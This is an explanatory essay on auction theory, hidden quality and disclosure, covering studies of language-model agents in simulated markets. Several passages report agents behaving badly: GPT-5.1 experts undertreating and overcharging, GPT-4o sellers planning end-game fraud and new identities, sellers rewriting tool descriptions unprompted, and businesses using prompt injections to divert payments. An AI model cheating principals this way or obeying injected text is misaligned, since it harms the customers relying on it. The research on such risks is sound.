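Of the 114 tracts, 74 had more than one neighbouring firm, and competition between neighbours should have eliminated most of their profit on these tracts. But fewer than a quarter of them received bids from more than one neighbour, and profits on the 74 weren't significantly lower than on the other 40. Hendricks and Porter conclude that neighbours probably coordinated their bids, which no law then prohibited in these auctions. The government's main defence was to refuse the highest bid, as it did on 15% of tracts next to known deposits and 7% of the others.

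It is less clear whether oil companies suffered from the winner's curse in undrilled areas. Three Arco employees argued in 1971 that the curse explained the industry's poor returns on leases from the 1960s, but according to Rasmusen, later studies found that returns hadn't been unusually low. The highest bid for one Texas tract was more than a hundred times the lowest, but bids can vary widely even if every firm corrects for the curse.

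### When publishing information raises the price

A seller can reduce the informed bidder's advantage by publishing what it knows. In the one-dollar example, suppose the seller truthfully announces whether the item is worth more or less than 50 cents. This halves the range of values the uninformed agent must consider, so the informed agent's average gain falls from 16.7 cents to 8.3 and the seller's average revenue rises from 33.3 cents to 41.7. Publishing the exact value would raise average revenue to 50 cents.

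Milgrom and Weber proved a general result for bidders who are in symmetrical positions and whose information is affiliated. Affiliation roughly means that a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. If two estimates can each be high or low, it requires that

Pr(both high) × Pr(both low) ≥ Pr(only the first high) × Pr(only the second high).

A seller that commits to publishing everything it knows then gets at least as high a price, on average, as with any other reporting policy. Publishing only good news doesn't work, because bidders who know the policy treat silence as bad news. Bidders profit from what only they know, so a price that depends on more shared information leaves them less profit. Economists call this the linkage principle.

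The same principle favours open auctions. In the used-car example, the average price is $2,000 below the car's value in a first-price auction and $1,500 below it in a second-price auction. In an ascending auction where everyone can see rivals drop out, it is only $1,000 below, because the first agent to leave reveals the lowest estimate to the others.

The principle has several exceptions:

- **Information that separates the bidders.** Suppose a golf shop and a cookware shop bid in a second-price auction to show an advertisement to a website visitor, who is equally likely to be a golfer or a cook. Each shop values its own kind of customer at $10 and the other kind at nothing. If neither knows which kind the visitor is, both bid $5 and the website earns $5. If the website tells them, one bids $10, the other bids nothing, and the website earns nothing, even though the right shop now always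 wins.
- **Minimum prices.** Bad news can drive away bidders who would otherwise have met the seller's minimum. Milgrom and Weber's result still holds if the seller adjusts the minimum to the news.
- **Several units.** The principle can fail when bidders may buy more than one unit, as Perry and Reny showed in 1999.
- **Collusion.** Open bidding makes it easier for a group of bidders to keep the price low. If the group has chosen who will win and another member breaks the agreement, the chosen winner can simply bid again. In a first-price auction with sealed bids, the cheat can win with one slightly higher bid.

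For disclosure to raise the seller's revenue, bidders also have to believe the seller and bid sensibly. Agents that fall for the winner's curse in the used-car auction overpay by $3,000 on average, so a seller that published the car's true value would lose that extra revenue.

### Language models as bidders

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o bid against one another in common-value auctions.

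| Number of bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners that profited | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners that profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

*Profit of the winning GPT-4o bidder.*

In first-price auctions with seven bidders, no winner made money. Losses were smaller in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid instead of its own. Experiments with people have also found that losses grow with the number of bidders.

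The paper also reports results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025. In sealed-bid auctions with private values, GPT-5-mini's bids were within 1.4% of the theoretical bids on average, while GPT-4o's were off by 28% in one first-price setting. In common-value auctions, GPT-5-mini's average deviation was 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules, compared with 60% and 41% for GPT-4o. Reasoning helped, but it didn't solve the harder problem of working out what winning implies about the item's value. The paper gives winners' profits only for GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini's errors cost it money.

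Experience in similar auctions may not help either. GPT-4o's bids didn't improve over 15 rounds of private-value auctions, although it had access to all the earlier bids and its own profits.

Recent work on newer models has mostly tested simpler problems. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti and Hoseini, 2026) gave six small open reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid, based on eBay prices and a simulated advertising market. When the models had room to finish reasoning, five of the six achieved 91% to 100% of the improvement that an exact calculator, which gave the best possible score, made over a model that didn't reason. These models can evidently pick a good bid once they have the right probabilities, but in a common-value auction they would also have to judge how much the item is worth if they win. The language-model bidders in *Engineering Simplicity*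 (2026) didn't have to make that judgment either, because each had a private value that it knew exactly.

*InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) tested what happens when the auctioneer knows more than the bidders. Ten GPT-4o agents bid in second-price auctions. At first they did not know what the item was worth to them, but the auctioneer knew all ten values and chose what to tell each agent. Some agents learned their exact value. Others learned only whether their value was in the high or low group, sometimes along with the group's average. Agents told only their group tended to bid further from their true value, and also telling them the average reduced this error.

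In Yin's experiment, the auctioneer earned most by telling the highest-value bidders only which group they were in and the group's average value. Withholding exact values can raise the price in a second-price auction. If the top two values are 95 and 85 cents, full disclosure gives a price of 85 cents. If both agents hear only that their group's average is 90 cents, both bid 90 cents and the auctioneer earns 5 cents more. But half the time the item goes to the agent that values it less. The agents didn't know the auctioneer's disclosure policy, and they might have bid differently if they had.

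Yin used GPT-4o for every bidder, and Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran each model in separate auctions, so neither experiment shows whether a model that corrects for the winner's curse profits against one that doesn't. The one-dollar example suggests that much of what the weaker agent loses may go to the seller.

### An operator that sees every bid

A sealed bid protects a bidder only if rivals can't see it before they bid. In April 2025, a US federal court found that Google had broken antitrust law through its control of two advertising systems, DoubleClick for Publishers and AdX. DoubleClick for Publishers is software that websites use to choose which advertisements to show, and AdX is an exchange where advertisers bid for the space.

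Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) describes two policies that the court treated as part of the conduct that kept competitors from growing. "First Look" let bids on AdX, Google's ad exchange, win before the website's software had received bids from other exchanges, even though AdX's price was sometimes lower. "Last Look" let AdX adjust its bids after receiving the highest bid from a rival exchange. The court didn't rule that an auction operator breaks the law simply by seeing all the bids.

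Suppose an advertiser on the favoured exchange values a space at $6 and would have submitted a sealed bid of $5. If the exchange can see that the best rival bid is $4, the advertiser can win with $4.01, and the website earns 99 cents less.

A last look does more damage when the item is worth the same to every bidder. In the one-dollar example, the informed agent would see the other agent's bid before bidding. If the uninformed agent bids 40 cents, the informed agent takes every item worth more than that and leaves the rest, which are worth 20 cents on average. Any positive bid loses money, so the uninformed agent should stop bidding. The seller's revenue then falls from 33 cents to almost nothing. Even an operator with no information of its own benefits from a last look, because it can infer from a well-informed rival's bid what that rival thinks the item is worth.

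Some auctions have openly given one buyer this right. Rasmusen notes that at open art auctions in France, the Louvre's representative could claim a painting after the last bid, at that price. Other bidders at least knew the rule and could bid accordingly.

In 2026, the judge in the Google case refused to order a breakup but accepted most of the conduct changes the two sides had proposed. AdExchanger's *Google Won’t Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business* reports that Google had promised not to use First Look or Last Look to adjust its bids for advertising space on the open web, and that the company says it stopped doing so years ago. One proposed judgment published by the Department of Justice would bar Google from bringing back either feature. The judge's first, short filing did not list all the remedies.

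The owner of a marketplace for AI agents would face the same temptation if it also ran an agent that bid there. A developer could be in a similar position without owning the marketplace, because the bids of every agent that uses its models may pass through its servers. In a second-price auction, a marketplace operator that earns a share of the price can also profit by adding a false bid. If the two highest bids are $10 and $6, a false bid of $9.99 raises the price from $6 to $9.99.

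A losing agent can't detect a last look from one auction, because a bidder without one might also have won by a cent. Over hundreds of auctions, though, sealed bids should produce a wide range of winning margins, while a bidder with a last look will keep winning by the smallest amount the rules allow. Losing bidders can find that pattern only if the operator publishes the winning bids.

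## Hidden quality and markets that fail

In the one-dollar auction, the item always sold, no matter how little the bidders knew about it. A used-car owner, by contrast, can refuse a low price and keep the car. Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that such refusals can shut down a whole market.

Suppose used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. A car of quality *q* is worth *q* dollars to its owner and 1.5*q* dollars to a buyer, so every sale would create a gain, averaging $25. But only the owner knows *q*. At any price *p* up to $100, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, so they are worth an average of 0.75*p* to buyers. A buyer would lose a quarter of the price on average, so no cars sell.

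Owners of the best cars leave the market first. A buyer who expected a typical car would pay $75. At that price, owners who value their cars at more than $75 drop out, and the remaining cars are worth only $56.25 to buyers on average. If the price falls to $56.25, more owners drop out, and the average value to buyers falls to $42.19.

The market would survive if buyers valued cars twice as much as owners did, or if buyers knew more about each car's quality. Suppose an inspection can show only whether a car's quality is above or below 50. Cars in the upper half are worth $112.50 to buyers on average, so all of them can sell at $100. The lower half still doesn't sell, but this crude test recovers three quarters of the possible gains from trade.

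### When the buyer never finds out

A car buyer eventually discovers how good the car is, but the buyer of a credence good may never learn its quality. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheaper one would have been enough. Medical or legal advice can have the same problem.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 in every role. Four experts competed for four consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth $10 to the consumer, and a consumer who stayed out of the market kept $1.60.

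In the free market, experts could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem (overtreatment), or giving the cheap one and charging for the expensive one (overcharging). Under verifiability, consumers could see which treatment they got, so experts could not overcharge. Under liability, experts had to solve the problem.

In theory, verifiability should be enough to make experts honest. Competition should lead them to charge $3 and $7, so they earn $1 on either treatment and have no reason to choose the wrong one. Consumers can work this out from the prices.

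GPT-5.1 didn't follow this logic. In a one-round market with no rules, consumers visited experts only when the experts were told to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Consumers were right to avoid the default experts and those told to maximise their own payoff, since both always planned to undertreat and overcharge. But they also avoided experts told to care only about fairness, who were mostly honest. Even at those experts' higher price, about $8, a solved problem would have left the consumer with $2.

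Under verifiability, every consumer visited the default experts, who charged about $4 for the cheap treatment and $7 for the expensive one, and so earned more from the cheap one. A consumer who always gets the cheap treatment gains $1 on average, which is less than they would gain by staying out of the market. Liability worked best, because every consumer took part and experts solved every problem, although the default and self-interested experts charged $8 whatever the problem.

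Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without liability. Prices fell and most consumers entered, but the default and self-interested experts kept cheating. The table compares these markets with a 2011 experiment in which people played almost the same game.

| Experts | Consumers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Expert's earnings | Consumer's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% → 88% | 73% → 53% | $2.36 → $1.96 | $1.21 → $2.18 |
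| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% → 99% | 100% → 100% | $2.04 → $0.69 | $1.61 → $1.33 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% → 89% | 100% → 97% | $1.31 → $0.54 | $2.50 → $1.93 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% → 94% | 2% → 0% | −$0.01 → $0.85 | $5.55 → $4.04 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 100% → 100% | 6% → 3% | −$0.82 → $0.31 | $6.23 → $5.56 |

*Free market → verifiability, averages per round, when consumers couldn't recognise individual experts. Human experts also received $1.60 when they had no customers.*

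People cheated less when consumers could see the treatment, but GPT-5.1 experts without instructions to consider others barely changed their behaviour. Instructing them to be fair or to maximise the combined payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment, though in the free market the experts who followed these instructions earned nothing or lost money. GPT-5.1 consumers also tended to choose the cheapest expert. An expert with any customers typically had three or more of the four consumers, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets.

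The reported earnings are less reliable than the rates of cheating. Erlei and Meub report that verifiability reduced the default market's total income from $14.60 to $8.04 a round. But if half of all problems are big and experts undertreat every big one, each sale creates $3 on average, and the total can't average more than $12 a round. The market without verifiability must have had unusually many small problems, while the one with it had unusually many big ones. More consumers bought under verifiability, so with the same mix of problems, total income should have risen slightly.

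### A marketplace where agents can ask

The GPT-5.1 consumers had little information except prices. Agents that can talk could ask sellers about quality, and could ask many more sellers than a person would. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated marketplace at Microsoft to study this, described in *Magentic Marketplace*. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors.

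A customer might want a particular dish at a place with live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, received offers and paid for one. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The researchers measured welfare as the total value of customers' purchases minus what they paid, and compared nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

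When the search tool returned the three best matches, markets run on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Results were worse when agents had to write their own queries and page through lists. Even so, most of the commercial models did better than a buyer that knew every price but nothing about amenities and chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, so conversation did give customers information they lacked.

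When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

They also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first in some settings. The researchers estimated that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This bias does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but when quality differs, a seller gains more from a faster agent than from a better product.

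Sellers can also lie when asked. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the strongest injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the model was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake awards and reviews also worked on these three models. Businesses gain little from earning real awards if buyers' agents believe fake ones.

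Later work has taken up both problems. *PriceBench* (2026), which studies how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, interprets a model's choices only if the model passes a test for order effects. *MemoryArena* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturiser for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept looking and found one for $13.45. This single example doesn't show how often either group of models buys the first suitable product. *Toolflation* (2026) studies sellers running on models from five developers and buyers running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that seller agents distort markets for software tools by rewriting the tools' descriptions to attract AI buyers, without being told to.

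### Agents as lemons

An agent that hires another agent has the same problem as the car buyer. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that hires another to summarise the indemnity clauses of a contract. The hired agent runs on a cheaper model and returns a fluent summary that gets the clauses wrong. The planner has no warning of this, because the common protocols for connecting agents let a provider list its skills but have no field for how often it performs them correctly.

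Suppose a reliable agent costs its provider $8 per job and does work worth $10 to the buyer, while a poor one costs $1 and does work worth $2. If a share *λ* of the agents are poor and buyers can't tell them apart, a job is worth 10 − 8*λ* dollars to buyers on average. Once more than a quarter of agents are poor, this average is below $8, and reliable providers lose money on every job. They will leave or switch to a cheaper model. More generally, good sellers leave when their product is worth more to them than an average product is worth to buyers (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001).

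So nobody pays for reliability, even though it would create a $2 gain on each job, and the principals bear the consequences of the mistakes. Mistakes add up when agents hire other agents. Mittal calculates that if three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only 61% of the time. Having several agents vote may not help much, because agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

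Buyers could test an agent on tasks whose answers they already know. But an agent that is right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting all ten tasks right in a ten-task test, and one that is right 85% of the time still has a 20% chance. The provider can also change the model after the test. Mittal therefore proposes independent test results that expire after a set time or when the model changes, which would help if buyers could verify them. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal on a working market.

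### Reputation and the fresh start

Reputation can make reliability profitable if cheating today costs enough business tomorrow. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either work honestly or take what its customers have entrusted to it and start again. In simplified form, honesty pays if

*G* ≤ *V* − *V′* + *κ*,

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *V* is the value of continuing with the present reputation, *V′* is the value of starting again and *κ* is the direct cost of doing so.

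Suppose an honest agent earns $10 a week, and a dollar next week is worth 98 cents now. Its future earnings are then worth $500. If cheating ends its career, its reputation protects customers against thefts of up to $500. If it can return under a new name for free and win back its customers after ten weeks, starting again is worth about $409, and its reputation protects customers only against thefts of up to about $91.

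A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because customers entrust the agent with more. A marketplace could discourage agents from starting over under new identities by treating every newcomer with suspicion, but honest newcomers would face the same suspicion until they had built a record.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest seller controlled several of the 12 seller accounts. When buyers' votes pushed the rating of one of these accounts below 30%, the seller replaced the account with a new one that started at 80%. All sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

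The cheat received less than 5% of sales revenue with three dishonest accounts and 10% to 17% with nine. The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but their purchases also fell from about ten per round to six. An instruction to compare each car's price, description and seller rating reduced the cheat's share of revenue by about 30% in the one setting where the researchers report its effect.

Real rating systems for agents can be much weaker. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a public registry that lets anyone register or rate an AI agent on a blockchain. By May 2026, the registry listed more than 170,000 agents on the three blockchains studied, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with a working service.

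The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from a new account. Raters don't have to prove they bought anything, and about 99% or more of ratings came with no evidence of any dealings with the agent. A rating can also be almost any number. One agent's 1,552 ratings averaged 99.9, and a single new rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

Even if ratings were limited to between 0 and 100, one perfect score would lift the median agent's average to 90. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, posting a rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated because their accounts traced back to a common source of funds. This doesn't prove that one person controlled the accounts, but without these reviewers'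 ratings, 78% to 87% of the rated agents on two of the blockchains would have no ratings.

Honest ratings also do little unless buyers act on them. In some of Erlei and Meub's 16-round markets, consumers could recognise experts who had treated them badly. Self-interested experts still undertreated every big problem, and consumers kept coming back, paying $4.11 on average. A consumer gains an average of 89 cents on those terms, but would get $1.60 by staying away.

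### Warranties and liability

A seller can also back its claims with money. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared a market that had only ratings with one where sellers could also offer a warranty. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 from selling a high-quality product honestly and $6 from selling a low-quality one as high-quality. A seller who offered a warranty put $8 in escrow. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the product's quality and received the $8 if the seller had lied.

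A seller that cheats under warranty therefore loses $2 if the buyer challenges it. If buyers challenge a share *x* of bad products, cheating earns 6 − 8*x* dollars on average, which is less than a seller earns from honest high-quality trade once *x* exceeds 25%. Buyers have good reason to challenge, since they gain $7 if they are right.

With ratings alone, fraudulent sales averaged 46 out of 357 per run. With warranties available, they fell to 14 out of 462, and both sides earned more. The researchers also asked the sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans. All of them intended to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and 63% said they planned to return under a new identity. Human sellers may do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study in which negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

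Each result is an average of only five runs, and warranties weren't the only thing that reduced fraud. In a separate test, sellers could message one another and received news of higher fees, a price war or debts. With ratings alone, these sellers made 7 to 10 fraudulent sales per run, fewer than sellers made with warranties in the main experiment. Warranties made little difference during the price war, when there were 8 fraudulent sales with them and 10 without.

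A deposit still protects the buyer if the seller vanishes, because the money is already in escrow. Liability after the fact depends on finding someone to hold responsible, so an agent that can change its name may escape it unless a persistent identifier leads back to its principal. But deposits make honest work more expensive. If capital costs 1% a month, an agent that has to deposit $10,000 pays $100 a month, which a small provider may not be able to afford. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit can discourage cheating but also change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

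Both remedies work only if someone can establish that the seller cheated. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, a $1 challenge always revealed the truth. A customer whose car runs again has no such way to find out whether it needed the expensive repair. Erlei and Meub's liability rule worked because an unsolved problem is easy to see, but it didn't stop experts from charging $8 for a treatment that cost them $2.

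## When disclosure helps, when it harms and how it is verified

A provider with a good product may not need to put up a deposit if it can prove the quality before the sale. In 1981, economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that if such claims can be checked, almost every seller will choose to reveal the truth. This argument is known as unravelling.

Suppose four providers rent out AI agents whose work on a job is worth $10, $20, $30 and $40 to a customer. Each provider can prove its agent's quality for free, and customers pay what they expect the work to be worth. If all four providers stay silent, customers pay the average, $25, so the $40 provider does better by proving its quality. The remaining agents are worth $20 on average, so the $30 provider proves its quality too. The average then falls to $15, and the $20 provider does the same. Only the $10 provider gains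 nothing by proving its quality, and customers can infer from its silence that its agent's work is worth $10.

If proof costs $6, the process can stop halfway. Once the top two providers have revealed their quality, the $20 provider earns $15 by staying silent and only $14 after paying for proof. If proof costs $12, the process can stop after the first step. But if customers already assumed that every silent agent was worth $10, the $20 provider would pay $6 for proof.

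A provider may also be silent because it is too new to have any test results. Suppose this is true of half the providers at each level. Even if every $30 and $40 provider with results reveals them, the silent agents are worth about $21.67 on average. A $20 provider with results therefore gains by staying silent, because customers can't tell it from a new one. If nobody can check claims, every provider will say that its agent is worth $40, and customers will learn nothing.

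The argument also requires customers to be suspicious of silence, and people often aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could choose whether to show it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld news had predicted this accurately.

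In the example, if customers pay $22 for a silent agent, the $10 and $20 providers will both stay silent, and their customers will overpay by $7 on average. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A principal could instruct its AI buying agent to treat a missing test result as a bad one.

### Revealing part of a price limit

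Buyers can also benefit from proving something about themselves. In the earlier example, the item cost the seller nothing and buyers valued it at between $0 and $100. The seller charged everyone $50, so half of them did not buy it. But a buyer who proved that the item was worth exactly $40 to them would gain nothing, because a seller that could make a final offer would charge $40.

Suppose buyers can instead prove only that their value is below $50. Buyers who can prove this will do so, and the seller's best price for them is $25. The seller infers that the other buyers value the item at $50 or more and still charges them $50. Nobody is worse off, and because three quarters of buyers now get the item, the seller's average earnings rise from $25 to $31.25 and the buyer's average gain rises from $12.50 to about $15.60.

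This works because the proof is vague. It also has to concern the buyer's true value, not just the limit in an agent's mandate.

### What happened when every agent saw everything

In November 2026, Erdogan and colleagues tested how much agents should know about one another in a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading one unit. Each agent submitted one price and could not discuss or revise it. The auction then matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. As in the two-party version, a pair traded at the midpoint if its prices allowed a deal.

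With coarse disclosure, the agents saw the buyers ranked by value and the sellers ranked by cost, but not the amounts. With full disclosure, they saw every value and cost. Each of the ten models played all six roles in 30 markets.

| Model | Rankings only | All values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
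| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

*Share of the possible gains from trade achieved in self-play, for five of the ten models.*

Full disclosure lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Many of the profitable pairs that the auction formed failed to trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. If every profitable pair had traded, the markets would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains with either kind of disclosure, so the agents weren't matched with the wrong partners.

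Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40. If they know only the rankings, the buyer might bid $65 and the seller might ask $50, so they trade at $57.50. If both know both numbers, the seller might ask $70 because the buyer can afford it, while the buyer bids $50 because the seller can accept it. They then don't trade, and together they lose a gain of $40.

With full disclosure, sellers on every model in the experiment set prices further above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. Disclosure did the most harm where the smallest gain from any worthwhile trade was $35 to $50, which left the most to bargain over. Where that smallest gain was only $2 to $8, full disclosure led several models, including GPT-6 Sol, to complete more trades.

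Exact numbers did help a side when only that side had them. In a smaller test of four models, where everyone knew which side had the numbers, the sellers' share of the gains rose when only the sellers saw them and fell when only the buyers did.

In the bargaining experiment, sellers who could make a single final offer also benefited from knowing both limits, the buyer's value and their own cost, as theory predicts. All ten models earned more as sellers with this knowledge than when they knew only that a deal was possible. With GPT-5.1, the seller's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 69% to 97% when both sides knew both limits. When the buyer made the final offer instead, the same knowledge reduced the seller's share from 27% to 0.4%.

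### Whether better play would prevent the losses

Full disclosure doesn't have to prevent trades. In the $80 and $40 example, both agents could name $60, or any other price between their limits, and neither would gain by changing its price alone. With three buyers and three sellers, every worthwhile trade could also happen at a single well-chosen price.

But failing to trade can also be an equilibrium. If the seller asks $80 and the buyer bids $40, neither can profit by changing its price alone. Better calculation therefore doesn't guarantee a deal. The agents also need a shared idea of which price to name, such as the midpoint, and agents from different developers may not have one.

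Erdogan and colleagues also ran the auction with two models at a time, one playing the buyers and the other the sellers. They tested all six pairings of Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1. Full disclosure reduced the gains in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. This included the three pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had done better with full disclosure when it played against itself.

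More capable models won't necessarily avoid the problem, since Opus 5.5 lost about 30 points and the smaller Sonnet 5 lost less than two. But the researchers set every model to low reasoning effort and gave the agents no chance to learn from earlier auctions. They also didn't repeat identical runs to see how much a model's answers vary by chance.

Letting agents name a price a second time would probably help more than improving their reasoning. The agents in the household-goods experiment also named prices simultaneously, but they had up to six rounds and almost always reached a deal. A marketplace could also keep exact values private and publish only rankings. With rankings alone, most of the models in the table achieved about 95% or more of the possible gains.

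Exact information is more useful when good trades are hard to find. Erdogan and colleagues also had two agents barter goods they valued differently. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved half the possible gain when they knew only their own values, and all of it when they also knew which good the other preferred. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent demanded two units for one, and the total gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

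Across 90 such markets with two goods, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum with rankings to 90.8% with exact values. Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, so the single example wasn't typical of Sonnet. With rankings, GPT-6 Sol had little room to improve, while Sonnet 5 was still missing good trades. With ten goods, which allow far more trades, exact values increased the gains for nine of the ten models and barely changed GPT-6 Sol's.

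A mediator could use the exact values without showing them to the negotiators. In another test, a separate copy of the same model proposed a trade to maximise the combined gain, and both agents could accept or refuse. With exact values, mediation came close to the maximum for all four models tested. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values. But firms would have to trust the mediator with their secrets. The mediator in this experiment also received the true values automatically, while a real one would have to ask for them, which would give each side a reason to lie.

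### When published prices help sellers collude

Disclosure can also harm customers by showing sellers what their rivals charge. In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Firms already published list prices but gave secret discounts, typically of 25% to 31%. The council hoped builders would use the figures to shop around.

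Instead, average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) argue that publication weakened competition. A firm has less reason to offer a secret discount if rivals will soon find out and match it.

Suppose a concrete firm earns $100 a month as long as it and its rivals keep prices high. If it secretly undercuts them, it earns $200 a month until they notice and $80 a month afterwards. Suppose also that a dollar next month is worth 98 cents now. Keeping the high price is worth $5,000. Undercutting is worth about $5,290 if the rivals take a year to notice, but only about $4,350 if they notice after three months. Publishing prices can therefore keep them high by helping rivals notice undercutting sooner, even if the firms never discuss prices.

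The timing in Denmark fits this explanation. The council released the first figures in April 1994, and prices at four plants in and around Aarhus rose by 20% to 25% between April and July. The plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but those differences later shrank to between 2% and 4%, and the largest discounts disappeared.

Albaek and colleagues considered other causes of the price increase. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But production was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987, when it was more than 50% higher, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices were flat, and the price of cement fell. Concrete prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the council covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were far apart and had few competitors to coordinate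 with.

The evidence would be stronger if it included prices from before 1994 or from regions where the council published nothing. The council had some earlier data but wouldn't release it to the researchers. It stopped publishing the prices in 1996, noting that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

Reliable information made coordination easier. The firms' trade association didn't collect these prices, and Albaek and colleagues suggest its members would have had reason to misreport their discounts. The council collected invoice prices itself, so competitors could trust the figures. Verified prices or pricing rules could also make coordination easier for AI agents, and an agent that checks rivals' prices every hour would notice a discount much sooner than a quarterly newsletter could report it. To reduce this risk, a marketplace could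 publish averages instead of individual prices, or give a verified price only to the customer who asked for it, though rivals might pose as customers.

### Proving an estimate and proving a rule

A buyer offered a personalised price, for example, would like evidence about the seller's agent. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment in which personalised prices, compared with the best uniform price, raised expected profit by 19% and cut consumers' total gain by 23%, although more than 60% of customers paid less. A seller might reassure buyers by promising to leave them a fixed share of the item's value, but the two sides may disagree about that value.

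Suppose both principals want the buyer to keep at least 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $50 and offers a price of $40. The buyer's agent estimates it at $45 and refuses to pay more than $36. Both agents follow the same rule, and they don't trade. If *η* is the share that the seller promises to leave, *σ* is the share that the buyer requires, and *mˢ* and *mᴮ* are the two estimates, a deal requires

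(1 − *η*)*mˢ* ≤ (1 − *σ*)*mᴮ*.

Proof that the seller's agent followed its pricing rule wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the buyer would need to know more about why the seller's estimate is higher. Xie therefore distinguishes evidence that an agent followed its pricing rule from evidence of its signal, which is the information it received about the item's value.

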